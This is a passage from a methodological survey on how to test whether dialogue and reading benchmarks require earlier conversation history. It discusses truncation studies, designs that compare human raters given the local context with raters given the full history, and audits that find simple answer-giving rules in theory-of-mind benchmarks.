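Scores on the easy version of each dialogue make that explanation doubtful. Qwen2.5-72B scored 48.7% on the hard version and 49.3% on the easy one, and Llama-3.3-70B did slightly better on the hard version. If finding a remark in the history were the main obstacle, the models should have done much better on the easy version, where the question is self-contained. The models struggled to choose between the two facts in the snippet. On the hard version, Qwen2.5-72B picked the correct reply 48% of the time and the irrelevant fact 33% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B picked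 the irrelevant fact more often than the correct reply.

The scoring method may partly explain the low scores on CHARPEval. A reply can be probable because its wording is common, whether or not it answers the question. A Mixtral model scored between 46% and 52% on CHARPEval, yet human raters had accepted 64% of Mixtral's own replies to the hard dialogues and 71% to the easy ones. CHARPEval is a harder test than FaithDial, but its low scores are weak evidence about how models use the history unless scores differ between the easy and hard versions.

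### The MultiWOZ critique

*Where is the context?* (Mosig, Vlasov and Nichol, 2020) made an earlier and broader claim about history in MultiWOZ. It examined the task of predicting what the booking system does next, such as recommending a hotel or asking for a date. It first had to deal with a separate problem, which was that the people playing the system often responded differently in identical situations. Several responses were reasonable, so no model could have predicted them all.

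To measure this, they built a program that memorised which action followed each sequence of up to ten events (user inputs or system actions). Its F1 score was only 0.84, even on the dialogues it had memorised. They then added labels for whether a venue was available, merged similar actions, removed most cases of the system asking whether the user wanted anything else, and dropped dialogues that were still ambiguous. The program scored 1.00 on the 1,691 of 8,534 dialogues that remained.

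They trained three prediction models on the last ten events or only the last two, which are the latest user input and the system action before it. Two of the models used labels for what each speaker did, and the third read the text itself. These are their F1 scores on held-out dialogues:

| Model | All dialogues: 10 events | All dialogues: 2 events | Unambiguous dialogues: 10 events | Unambiguous dialogues: 2 events |
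|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, using labels | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| TED, using labels | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| TED, using text | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

On the unambiguous dialogues, no model gained more than 0.01 from the eight older events. Mosig and colleagues blame the data rather than the models, because earlier work showed that TED can use relevant remarks from much further back. They suspect that the crowd workers, who were only pretending to want a hotel, hurried through the conversation and had no reason to return to earlier remarks.

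That explanation is plausible, but the result comes from the filtered dialogues. On all the dialogues, the older events added 0.04 to the scores of both label-based models. The filtering may have removed some dialogues in which history mattered, since a longer conversation has more points at which two copies can diverge. Mosig and colleagues' example is also less clear than they suggest. A user picks a hotel and asks for five nights, and the system asks for the day and the number of guests. They say that anyone could predict this question from the last two turns. But only the older turns could show whether the user had already given those details, in which case the sensible next step would be to book the room.

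The MultiWOZ result also applies to only one task. The intent-labelling study by Ghosal and colleagues used the same collection, and there the earlier turns did help. A truncation curve is measured on one set of questions, so researchers can't assume it holds for other questions about the same dialogues.

### What newer models do with real chats

The FaithDial and MultiWOZ experiments used small models trained for a single task. Work on conversational question answering from the same period also found that a short history was often best. *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (2025) describes systems that did best with the last two turns on the CoQA and QuAC benchmarks, and another that did best with five or six.

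Newer models show a similar pattern on real chats. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, write the next reply in conversations between people and chatbots, using different parts of the history. GPT-5 then compared each reply with one written from the full history. Keeping only the last exchange before the user's current message often gave replies of similar quality, but deleting that exchange too made them substantially worse.

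Part of the reason is that people often don't refer back to earlier messages. Huang and colleagues counted 36.4% of user messages after the first as able to stand alone. A model's earlier replies can also cause errors. In one chat, a user asked for code using a method called UMAP, then asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. When the history included the model's earlier reply, the model copied a setting from the UMAP code into the new code and introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote the code correctly.

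These results concern ordinary requests, which were not chosen for their dependence on a distant remark. They suggest that a benchmark made from unfiltered chats will contain many items that can be answered from the local context alone, but they don't show that current models can't use older turns.

### Why a flat curve is ambiguous

If restoring the older turns doesn't change a score, the items may be answerable without those turns, or the model may have failed to find or use them. The older turns may also have helped with some items and misled the model on others, so that the gains and losses cancelled out.

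*OnePred* (2026) gives an example in which similar scores with and without the earlier turns misleadingly suggested that those turns were useless. The task is to predict a user's next query from a real conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.18 with only the current turn and 40.81 with the full history. When it kept a short running memory of the conversation instead, it scored 3.4 points higher than with the full history. The earlier turns therefore contained useful information, unless writing the memory helped the model for some other reason.

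A more direct check is to give the model only the relevant part of the history. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *M3Exam*, a benchmark of 5,150 questions about invented users' chats with an assistant. Each user has 14 to 18 sessions, which include images and documents. They recorded which sessions each question depends on, then tested four models with only those sessions and with the full history. All four models scored higher with only the relevant sessions on all four measures of answer quality.

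| Model | Score lost with the full history |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | up to about 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.04 to 0.07 on word matching, 0.19 as marked by a language model |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The full history contains everything in the relevant sessions, so in principle a model should do at least as well with it as with those sessions alone. The losses mean that a low full-history score on M3Exam is partly a failure to pick out the right material. They also mean that a model's score could rise when the history is long enough to include the decisive session, then fall as older sessions are added. Someone who compared only the shortest and longest histories might see no difference.

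However, some of the loss has a simpler cause. The researchers cut the longest histories to fit the models' input limits, so a few answers may have been missing. They also tested eight leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but gave them only the relevant sessions. Only one of those eight, Doubao-Seed-2.0, also appears in the full-history comparison. Its small loss suggests that strong models may lose much less than the Qwen models did.

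Supplying the relevant part, as the makers of LongSocialBench also did, turns an ambiguous curve into a more informative comparison:

| Recent turns only | Full history | Recent turns plus the relevant older ones | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The items do not need the older turns |
| Low | High | High | The items need the older turns, and the model uses them |
| Low | Low | High | The items need the older turns, but the model fails to pick them out |
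| Low | Low | Low | The model cannot make the inference, or the items are faulty |

The first row doesn't rule out shortcuts, since a model may score high on recent turns by relying on a revealing word rather than by understanding those turns. The third column makes the task easier in more than one way, because choosing the relevant turns for the model can itself hint at the answer.

Sun, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When History Helps and Hurts*, applied this comparison to questions about video and sound. Every item needs something from an earlier turn, either the question or the clip it refers to. Across 13 models, median accuracy was 93.7% when the models received the question and the clip together and 72.3% when they had to take one of them from the conversation. The models could nearly always answer the questions when given both together, so most of the difference reflects trouble using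 the history.

Models made the most errors when the latest clip supported a plausible wrong answer. In conversations of five user turns, median accuracy on questions about an earlier clip was 19.9% in this condition, compared with 78.9% when the latest clip gave little support to a wrong answer. Qwen3.7-Plus still scored 79.2% in the harder condition. Sun and colleagues refined the items partly so that history would have a measurable effect, so these gaps do not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary conversations.

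When nobody has marked the relevant turns, comparing results item by item can still reveal gains and losses that cancel out in the total score. Suppose a model gets 120 of 200 items right both with the last turn alone and with the full history. If they are the same 120 items, the older turns probably made no difference. If 30 items changed from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong, the older turns affected the model's answers, though not always for the better. Since answers can also vary from run to run, the researcher should repeat one of the conditions unchanged and count how many answers change.

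## Human raters with the local context and with the full history

When older turns make no difference to a model's score, either the items can be answered without those turns or the model can't use them. Human readers can help show which is true, because most adults can follow an ordinary conversation. If people answer an item correctly after reading the whole dialogue but not after reading only its last two turns, the answer must depend on earlier turns.

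### The two-group design

One group of raters answers each item from the local context, a second group answers it from the full history, and nobody sees the same item in both forms. The question, options, instructions and pay are the same for both groups. The difference between the groups' scores measures how much the older turns help a human reader.

Each rater sees only one version of an item, because raters can't forget what they have read. A rater who learns from the full history that Ana's trip depends on the car will use that knowledge if the same item later appears with only the local context. Showing the local context first is better, but raters may still stick to their first answer or take the extra text as a hint that it was wrong.

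A looser design lets raters ask for the context. *Effectiveness of Data-Driven Induction of Semantic Spaces and Traditional Classifiers* (2019) describes a 2014 study of irony in which three students labelled each of several thousand Reddit comments. They could ask to see the earlier comments or related pages, and the researchers recorded each request and each change of mind. This design can identify comments that readers find unclear, but not those they confidently misunderstand, because they have no reason to ask for context.

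Every rater can also work in both conditions, on different items. Half of them answer items 1 to 50 from the local context and items 51 to 100 from the full history, and the other half do the reverse. Both scores then come from the same people, so an unusually careful group can't distort the comparison. However, raters who have seen some full dialogues may start to guess what the local contexts leave out.

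Keeping the two groups of raters separate can be slow. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had crowd workers judge whether 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions were toxic, with or without the previous comment and the discussion's title. The platform could supply only 19 workers for one group and 23 for the other. For a larger collection of 20,000 comments, the researchers no longer required separate groups and gave each condition different comments. This gave them 196 and 286 workers, but they could no longer tell how the history changed the label of any one comment.

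### Choosing the window

The researcher should fix the size of the local context before collecting answers, because the result depends on it. In the Ana item, a two-turn window hides the condition on the trip, while nine turns hide nothing. If the window is so short that raters can't tell who "she" is, they will fail for a reason that has little to do with the intended inference. Adding a name usually solves this. Testing some items with two window sizes shows how much the size affects the result.

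Local context can also include turns after the one being judged. For *Beyond Turing* (2019), four researchers scored 120 dialogue replies, first seeing only what came before each reply and then also the user's next message. Their agreement rose in all four dialogue collections. For a bus information service, it rose from 0.36 to 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the rise may come from a change in the question, since the raters gave their own opinion in one condition and estimated the user's in the other. Still, the next turn often reveals how the listener took a remark, so raters with local context have an easier task if they see that turn.

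Raters in the full-history group may not read the history. In pilot tests, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that workers who received more of the preceding comments tended to ignore them all. They therefore showed only one earlier comment and asked whether it was more, less or equally toxic compared with the one being rated, which workers could not answer without reading it. A dialogue study could ask a similar question about an early turn, as long as that turn doesn't determine the item's answer.

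Careless reading can greatly lower accuracy. *STARC* (2020), a study of how to write reading questions, tested people on RACE, a large set of English exam questions about short passages. Paid online workers got 74.8% right, and students in a laboratory got 84.7% on a sample of the same material. The students may have been better readers, but a full-history score from online workers is probably lower than what attentive people would score.

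### What to ask, and how many people

Giving a "cannot tell" option to raters who see only two turns of a conversation makes the score hard to interpret, because cautious raters will choose it where bolder ones guess, and the chance level no longer applies. It is better to make all raters choose an answer and then ask how confident they are, with "I was guessing" as the lowest rating.

The confidence ratings help explain the answers. Local raters who are right and confident have probably found enough in the last turns to settle the question. Those who are right but say they guessed were probably lucky. If they are confident and wrong, the local context points to a distractor, as it does in the balanced version of the Ana item, where Leo's absence suggests a cancelled dinner.

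Raters can also name the turn their answer depends on. When Yadav and colleagues compared human and model inferences for DialToM, their instructions included a 0-to-3 score for whether both traced a speaker's mental state to the same moment in the dialogue. In a two-group study, asking for this turn would show whether full-history raters who answered correctly had used the turn the item's author intended.

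One rater per item is enough to estimate an average, but not to judge individual items. An item might count as solved when more than half of its raters choose the correct option. If every rater guessed at random among four options, 16% of items would still count as solved with three raters per item, 10% with five, and 2% with ten.

Agreement between raters is usually reported as kappa, which has the same form as the correction for guessing:

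kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Raters in the local group can agree closely and still be wrong. On the balanced Ana item, for example, they might agree almost perfectly on option B.

### Four outcomes for each item

With several raters per item in each group, every item falls into one of four classes.

| Local group | Full-history group | Likely explanation |
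|---|---|---|
| Solves it | Solves it | The last turns are enough, through a shortcut or because the intended inference needs nothing else |
| Fails | Solves it | The item needs the history |
| Solves it | Fails | The listed answer fits the last turns but conflicts with the history, or the long dialogue confused or tired the readers |
| Fails | Fails | The listed answer is wrong or ambiguous, or the inference is too hard for these raters |

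Only the items in the second row are history-dependent, meaning that people cannot answer them reliably from the local context but can when they also see the rest of the dialogue. The Ana item belongs in the second row when its options are balanced and in the first row when they are leaky. If the author had listed B as the correct answer by mistake, the item would probably be in the third row, because people who read the full dialogue would reject B.

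The bottom row can contain a large share of the questions. In the STARC study, three people judged each question with the passage in front of them. For 18.3% of the RACE questions, all three said there was not exactly one correct answer, compared with 3.4% of the questions in OneStopQA, the benchmark the study introduced. A low human score on RACE is therefore partly due to faulty questions.

Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, built a benchmark from the second row. Its items are passages from novels, 71% of them containing direct speech, and the task is to guess the last word. In one passage, a woman tells a man where to find the shutter. In the last sentence, he throws away his cigarette and takes "the ___", where the missing word is "camera".

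To enter the benchmark, a passage had to pass three steps:

1. One person guessed the word from the whole passage.
2. A second person did the same.
3. Up to ten other people, with three guesses each, all failed to guess it from the last sentence.

About 85% of passages failed at the first step, another 6–7% at the second and 3–5% at the third. That left roughly one in 25, at a cost of $1.24 per remaining passage. About half of the passages that two people could solve with the full text were therefore also solvable by someone who saw only the last sentence.

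Even if ten readers fail to guess a word from the last sentence, other readers might succeed. If a quarter of all readers could guess it, ten in a row would still fail about 6% of the time (0.75^10). An item can also require the history without requiring the intended inference. In more than 80% of LAMBADA passages, the missing word appears earlier in the text. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage was right 7% of the time, better than any of the language models that Paperno and colleagues tested in 2016.

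### A worked example

Suppose that 100 items have four options each, and that each group gives one answer per item. The local group gets 46% right and the full-history group 88%. Corrected for guessing, the scores are:

- local context: (0.46 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.28
- full history: (0.88 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.84

Since 0.28 is a third of 0.84, the local context alone accounts for a third of the raters' above-chance performance. A model that used only the last turns, and used them as well as the raters did, would also score 46%, so a score of 46% on this benchmark would not be evidence that a model follows the conversation.

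The 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points for the local score (1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 100)) and about 6 for the full-history score. Given these margins, the true share available locally could be between about a sixth and a half. Reducing the local margin to 5 points would take about 380 items.

Adding more raters to the same 100 items helps only a little, because people tend to find the same items easy or hard. If the first nine raters all solve item 12 from the last turn, a tenth adds almost no information. These margins of error are also valid only if the 100 items are a random sample of the benchmark, so a researcher who picks the most interesting dialogues has no basis for computing them.

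The correction works only if raters who don't know the answer guess at random among all the options, and local raters often don't. They might narrow every item down to about two plausible options and pick one, which would give a score near 46% even if no item were solvable from the local context. The last turns might also mislead them. If the local context drew every rater to a wrong option on 20 of the 100 items, the share of items they solved without guessing would be 35%, not 28%.

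The two averages don't determine the four classes either. If everything solvable locally is also solvable with the history, then 28% of items need only the last turns, 56% need the history, and neither group can solve the remaining 16%. But the averages would be the same if only 12% of items were solvable both ways and 16% were solvable only without the history. That would be strange, but a researcher can't rule it out without several answers per item.

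### Benchmarks that people have taken both ways

Reading and video benchmarks provide figures for this kind of comparison. The closest in design is the Children's Book Test, from *The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill et al., 2015). Each question is a sentence from a children's book with one word removed and ten words offered to fill the gap. Fifteen native English speakers answered a tenth of the test questions, with or without the 20 preceding sentences, and different people saw each version.

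In the STARC study, separate groups answered RACE and OneStopQA questions with and without the passage. *TVQA* (2018) gave workers questions about clips from television shows, either with the answer options alone or with the subtitles, the video or both as well. Each worker saw only one version of a question. The last column below gives the share of people's margin over chance that remained when material was withheld.

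| Benchmark | Hidden from one group | Without it | With everything | Chance | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 20 earlier sentences | 52.0% | 81.6% | 10% | 59% |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 20 earlier sentences | 71.6% | 82.8% | 10% | 85% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 20 earlier sentences | 67.6% | 70.8% | 10% | 95% |
| RACE | Passage | 39.3% | 74.8% | 25% | 29% |
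| OneStopQA | Passage | 31.9% | 80.7% | 25% | 12% |
| TVQA | Video and subtitles | 32.6% | 89.4% | 20% | 18% |
| TVQA | Video | 73.0% | 89.4% | 20% | 76% |

In the Children's Book Test, people evidently need the earlier sentences to work out who is meant, but hardly need them to choose between "on" and "at". An average over all the questions would hide this difference. On TVQA, the subtitles alone gave people about three quarters of what they could get from the whole clip, which suggests that a large part of the benchmark tests understanding of dialogue rather than of pictures.

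Hill and colleagues collected only one answer per question in each condition, which is too few to sort individual items into the four classes. Paperno and colleagues describe a separate analysis of a sample from the Children's Book Test, in which annotators couldn't guess the word in about a fifth of cases even with the context. They could guess many of the other words from the last sentence alone.

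### Visual Dialog without the history

Researchers disputed whether a model needs the image or the conversation at all in Visual Dialog. Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *History for Visual Dialog*, tested part of this question with people. They showed crowd workers an image and one question about it, without the earlier conversation, and asked whether they could answer. Three workers judged each of 1,035 cases, and the researchers kept the 885 on which at least two agreed.

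| What workers reported | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Can confidently answer from the image | 594 | 67.1% |
| Need to know what was discussed before | 97 | 11.0% |
| Can answer using common sense | 94 | 10.6% |
| Can only guess | 59 | 6.7% |
| Can't tell | 34 | 3.8% |
| Question not relevant to the image | 7 | 0.8% |

The instructions used a photograph with a dog, a boat and a mountain. "Are there any dogs in the image?" can be answered without the history, but "What is its color?" can't, because "its" could mean the dog's or the boat's. Workers also had to pass a short qualification test with two images.

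The original Visual Dialog paper reported that 98% of dialogues contain features, such as pronouns, that only the history can resolve. This is much higher than the 11%, in large part because it counts dialogues rather than questions. A dialogue has ten questions and needs only one such feature to count towards the 98%. If 11% of questions needed the history and were spread at random, about 69% of dialogues would contain at least one (1 − 0.89^10).

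Counting pronouns also overstates how often a question needs the history. The original paper found a pronoun in 38% of questions, but the image may show only one man whom "his" in "his hair" could mean, and the "it" in "Is it sunny?" refers to nothing. Agarwal and colleagues found that questions about the weather and the time of day were among the most common in the benchmark.

The 11% figure is probably too low. Some workers who answered "only guess" or "can't tell" might have known the answer after reading the conversation, and adding those cases would raise the share to 21%. The researchers also dropped 150 cases because no two workers agreed, and unclear questions are likely to be common among them. If all of these also needed the history, the share would be 33%. That is an upper limit rather than a likely value, but the estimate does vary widely with how doubtful cases are counted.

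Agarwal and colleagues then scored five versions of one model on the 97 questions that workers said needed the history. They used the measure that Das and colleagues had begun to favour, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives credit for ranking any acceptable answer near the top. Fine-tuning here means further training on people's judgements of which candidate answers are acceptable.

| How the model used the history | 97 questions, before fine-tuning | 97 questions, after | All validation questions, after |
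|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 52.1 | 58.7 | 70.8 |
| Added it to the text of the question | 54.8 | 61.4 | 70.8 |
| Used it to interpret the question | 53.8 | 62.9 | 71.3 |
| Linked it to the image first | 55.5 | 60.6 | 72.0 |
| Processed it separately from the image | 53.0 | 59.9 | 72.2 |

After fine-tuning, access to the history raised scores by 1.2 to 4.3 points on the 97 questions and by at most 1.4 points on the whole validation set. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that only a small part of the benchmark needs the history, and that models with access to it do better on that part. The figures support this, though the gains are modest. Even the best version scored about 8 points lower on the 97 questions than on the full set, so these questions may also be hard for other reasons.

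A model without the history still scored 58.7 on questions that people said they couldn't answer without it, partly because vague answers score well on this measure. One of the versions that used the history ranked "I cannot tell" or something equally non-committal first for 13 of the 97 questions. The researchers also published how often each version ranked the true answer first, but those percentages seem to cover all ten questions in each of the 97 dialogues. For example, one figure is 41.65%, which matches 404 out of 970 and can't be produced by any whole number out of 97.

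The study has two larger limitations as a test of the benchmark. Workers reported whether they could answer, but nobody checked whether their answers would have been right. Someone who read only the last two turns of the Ana item might well report complete confidence and then wrongly choose the dinner. Judgements about what a question needs can be wrong in other settings too. *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks* (2024) discusses a benchmark whose makers classified over 60% of its questions as visual and 29% as based on speech, yet people scored 63.4% with only the sound and 48.5% with only the picture.

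Agarwal and colleagues also had no full-history group, so nobody knows how many of their 97 questions people could have answered after reading the conversation. Some may belong in the bottom row of the four-outcome table. The questions are candidates for history-dependent items, and a second group of workers could have confirmed or rejected each one fairly cheaply.

### How the history changes people's ratings

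Many dialogue datasets contain people's judgements, such as how good a reply is, instead of answers that are right or wrong. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) studied how such judgements change with the amount of history shown. They took responses from 40 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. In each condition, three crowd workers rated each response's relevance on a two-point scale and three rated its usefulness on a three-point scale. Workers rating usefulness also saw the user's next message.

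| Earlier conversation shown | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some of it | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of it | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Only the user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Workers without the history rated more responses as relevant. Siro and colleagues suggest that these workers gave the recommendation the benefit of the doubt because they had no evidence against it. Missing context can therefore bias ratings in one direction as well as make them noisier. In a benchmark with right answers, the same tendency could lead a whole group of raters to choose the same wrong option.

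Seeing the full history made workers agree more about relevance but less about usefulness. Siro and colleagues give the example of a recommended film that the user had already mentioned but now says they intend to watch. Workers who see only the user's reply will call the recommendation useful, while those who have read the whole dialogue may disagree with each other.

The labels also changed. For relevance, the no-history and full-history labels matched for 61% of responses. For usefulness, they matched for only 15%, while labels picked at random from three equally common options would match a third of the time. This suggests a systematic shift in how people judged the responses, not just noise. But the study doesn't report how often two new groups of raters would give the same label under identical conditions, so it's hard to say how much of the relevance result is due to the history.

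Showing only the user's first request gave the highest agreement on both questions. People in these conversations usually say early what kind of film they want and don't change their minds, so the first request contains most of what a rater needs. It would not be enough for a conversation like Ana's, where a remark in turn 9 changes the meaning of turn 1.

Agreement among workers also doesn't show that their ratings were accurate, and Siro and colleagues note as a limitation that they had no ratings from the real users to compare with. Workers could take part in up to three conditions, so some may have judged the same response both with and without its history. A strict two-group design would prevent this.

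The toxicity study by Pavlopoulos and colleagues did use separate groups of raters for the two conditions. Seeing the previous comment changed the majority label of 13 of the 250 comments (5.2%), with nine becoming toxic and four becoming non-toxic. The percentage is low because most comments were harmless with or without context. Of the 20 comments labeled toxic in at least one condition, only seven were labeled toxic in both. With only three raters per group, some of the changes may be due to chance.

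A follow-up by the same group, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), also found that most scores stayed the same. When they did change, the context usually made a comment seem less toxic. The direction of the effect differed between these two similar studies, so missing history may not always bias raters in the same way.

### FriendBench

In *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), raters judged whether two people in a 20-second clip already knew each other or had just met. The study used separate groups of raters to find out which part of a conversation contains the answer. All 96 pairs discussed the same kind of question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so that the topic would not reveal the answer. Half the pairs were strangers, so guessing scores 50%.

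About 90 people read transcripts, another 90 or so listened to the audio, and a third panel watched the video with sound. The researchers excluded anyone who had already taken part in another panel. Each person judged 32 clips, which gave 25 to 35 ratings per clip in each condition.

| What raters received | Average person | Majority vote of people | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
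| Audio | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

Pooling the votes raised accuracy by 7 points for audio and 11 for video, as one would expect if each person noticed something real and made partly independent mistakes. Pooling made almost no difference for the transcripts. None of the nine text models did reliably better than chance either. The best of them called most pairs strangers, so it correctly classified 92% of the strangers but 21% of the pairs who knew each other.

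FriendBench shows the value of testing a second group with more information. If the researchers had tested only people with transcripts, they could not have told whether the task was impossible or the transcripts were inadequate. The video group's 72% shows that the clips contain usable evidence that the transcripts lack. However, FriendBench varies the channel and not the amount of history, so it doesn't measure how much older turns matter.

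Some pairs were consistently easier to read than others, so an average of 50% also doesn't mean that everyone was guessing. In every condition, pairs varied enough that if the average accuracy was 50%, a fairly easy pair would get about 66% or more and a fairly hard one 34% or less. People who read the transcripts apparently formed similar impressions, which were wrong about as often as they were right. A local-context group on a dialogue benchmark could also average at chance because the last turns reveal the answer on some items and mislead raters on others.

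Differences between pairs were six or seven times as large as differences between raters on the scale Girard and colleagues used. A study of this kind would probably gain more precision by spending money on more conversations than on more raters.

### Models can succeed where people fail

A model can answer items from the local context that people can't, so its success on those items doesn't show that it used the history. In the Children's Book Test, a neural language model that saw only the last sentence chose the right verb 81.3% of the time, compared with 71.6% for people who saw the same sentence and 82.8% for people who saw the full context. For prepositions, the model scored 80.2% from the last sentence, better than people did with or without the full context.

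Hill and colleagues suggest that the model did better on verbs because it had learned which ones are common in children's books from the 98 it was trained on, while people relied on their general knowledge of English. People did better on names, scoring 52.0% from the last sentence compared with the model's 40.8%.

RACE provides similar evidence with multiple-choice questions. People who saw no passage answered 39.3% correctly, while RoBERTa, trained and tested without the passages, answered 47.1% correctly. RoBERTa had trained on almost 88,000 questions, whereas each person answered four after two practice questions, which was too few to learn the exam writers' habits.

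The questions people guessed correctly were also almost unrelated to the ones the model guessed correctly. Both were right on 18% of RACE questions and 12% of OneStopQA questions. If their successes had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been 0.393 × 0.471 = 18.5% on RACE and 0.319 × 0.372 = 11.9% on OneStopQA. A person's failure to guess a question was therefore of little use in predicting whether RoBERTa would guess it. This is partly due to lucky guesses, which weaken any relationship.

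A current language model was trained on far more text than RoBERTa, so it may recognise an item whose answer seems undetermined to a human reader. The researcher therefore has to test the model on the same short version that the local group saw. If people who see only the last two turns score near chance on a set of items and the model scores 70% from the same turns, the model has some source of answers that those people lacked, and its score with the full history can't count as evidence that it followed the conversation.

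## Searching for simple rules and word patterns that give the answer

A partial-input test can show that something in a benchmark gives away the answers, but not what it is. A more direct method is to guess a cue, write it as a rule, and count how often the rule picks the correct answer, as Si and colleagues did with the rule of choosing the longest option in DREAM. Anyone can read such a rule and judge whether it is a shortcut. A rule can also use the dialogue, question and options together, so it can catch cues that disappear when part of the item is hidden, but it is hard to think of the right rules.

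### Asking a language model for rules

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, used a language model to search for simple rules that give the answer. They had been training models on Hi-ToM, a theory-of-mind benchmark in which a first-order question asks what Emma thinks, a second-order question asks what Aiden thinks Emma thinks, and so on. The trained model scored above 95% on third- and fourth-order questions but only 89.5% on the simpler first- and second-order ones, and its explanations made little sense. The researchers found a simple rule behind the high scores by hand, then audited eight theory-of-mind benchmarks for similar rules. Most of the eight use short stories instead of dialogues, but the method works the same way for both.

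1. Draw a small sample of items, balanced across question types, orders and correct answers.
2. Show a language model the complete items with their answers, and ask it for rules that might produce those answers, such as "choose the last container mentioned".
3. Write each rule as a short program that does no learning.
4. Run the program on items outside the sample.
5. Count the rule as a shortcut if its accuracy beats the chance level by at least 0.2 and a binomial test gives p below 0.05, meaning that guessing would do as well less than 5% of the time.

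Zhong and colleagues ran the procedure several times for each benchmark, and one successful rule was enough to flag it.

The fourth step matters because a language model can nearly always find some pattern in a few items. The number of items in that step matters too. If a model proposed 20 useless rules for four-option questions and the researcher ran each on only 20 items, at least one rule would more likely than not get at least nine right and pass both parts of the fifth step. On 100 items, a useless rule would almost never gain 0.2.

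### Scoring word patterns

The audit's other test needs no rules. It measures how closely surface features of the answer options, such as their length or the words they share with the story, go together with being correct. The measure is mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [ p(z, y) / ( p(z) p(y) ) ]

Here *Z* is the feature, *Y* is whether the option is correct, and the sum runs over every combination of the two. Dividing by the entropy of *Y*, which is the uncertainty about correctness without knowing the feature, scales the result to between 0 (no connection) and 1 (the feature fully determines whether the option is correct). Zhong and colleagues average this over all the features and flag a benchmark if the average is 0.15 or more.

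The two tests can disagree. Take a benchmark with two options per item, in which the longer option is correct 70% of the time. The options then divide as follows:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Longer option | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Shorter option | 0.15 | 0.35 |

If length had no connection with correctness, all four shares would be 0.25. The mutual information in bits is 0.70 × log₂(0.35 / 0.25) + 0.30 × log₂(0.15 / 0.25), which is 0.34 − 0.22 = 0.12. The entropy is 1 bit, so the normalised score is also 0.12, and the word-pattern test doesn't flag the benchmark. The rule test does flag it, because the rule "choose the longer option" has an accuracy of 0.70, which is 0.20 above chance.

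With two options this falls just short, since the word-pattern score would reach 0.15 if the longer option were correct about 72% of the time. The gap is wider with four options, where the longest would have to be correct about 57% of the time, 32 points above chance, for the score to reach 0.15.

A benchmark can also fail on the normalised score when the shortcut improves accuracy only slightly. If the longest of four options is never correct, the normalised score is just over 0.15 and the benchmark fails, but a rule that avoids the longest option and guesses among the rest scores only 33%, 8 points above chance.

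Averaging over features creates a worse problem, because useless features dilute a strong one. A cue that picks the correct one of two options 90% of the time scores 0.53 alone. Averaging it with three features unrelated to the answer lowers the score to 0.13, and the cue is missed. Even a perfect cue would fall below the threshold if averaged with six useless ones. Reporting the highest score next to the average would prevent this.

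### What the audit found

Four of the eight benchmarks failed: ExploreToM, ToMi, Hi-ToM and FANToM, which tests what people know after joining or leaving a conversation. The other four passed. They were OpenToM, the conversational benchmark ToMATO, and two benchmarks that combine text with video, MMToM and MuMA-ToM. These are the main rules that Zhong and colleagues report:

| Benchmark | Rule | Accuracy where it applies |
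|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | If the question asks "In which room", give the only room mentioned or the most prominent one | 98% |
| ExploreToM | If the question asks for a container, give the last one mentioned | 72% |
| ToMi | If the question contains "really" or "now", give the last container | 100% |
| ToMi | If the question contains "beginning", give the first container | 98% |
| FANToM | If the question asks whether someone knows something, answer "yes" when that person's name is in the short version of the conversation | 85% |
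| FANToM | If one of two options contains "does not provide", choose the other | 100% |
| Hi-ToM | Give the object's location when the outermost agent left | 95% |

The FANToM rules rely on wording, while the others mostly follow the order of events in the story. The two ExploreToM rules apply to 58% and 42% of the items and together get 87% right. Adding a third rule, which gives the first container as the answer to questions about the beginning, raises this to 91%.

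Those two shares add up to the whole benchmark, which would mean it has no yes-or-no questions. But Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, found that 22% of ExploreToM's questions have the answer "yes" and another 4% have the answer "no". Zhong and colleagues probably audited a version without yes-or-no questions. In the full version, always answering "yes" to these questions would be right about 85% of the time. The same imbalance could explain some of the rule's 85% accuracy on FANToM. That accuracy means little without a comparison to the share of "yes" answers.

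On the flagged benchmarks, the rules scored more than 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The gap shows how much a model could gain from the rules and that GPT-4o was not applying them consistently.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that shortcuts tend to work on questions about where things are, or where someone believes they are, but not on questions about intentions. Eight benchmarks are weak evidence for so general a claim, and OpenToM passed the audit even though many of its questions are about locations.

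### Why the hardest Hi-ToM questions were the easiest
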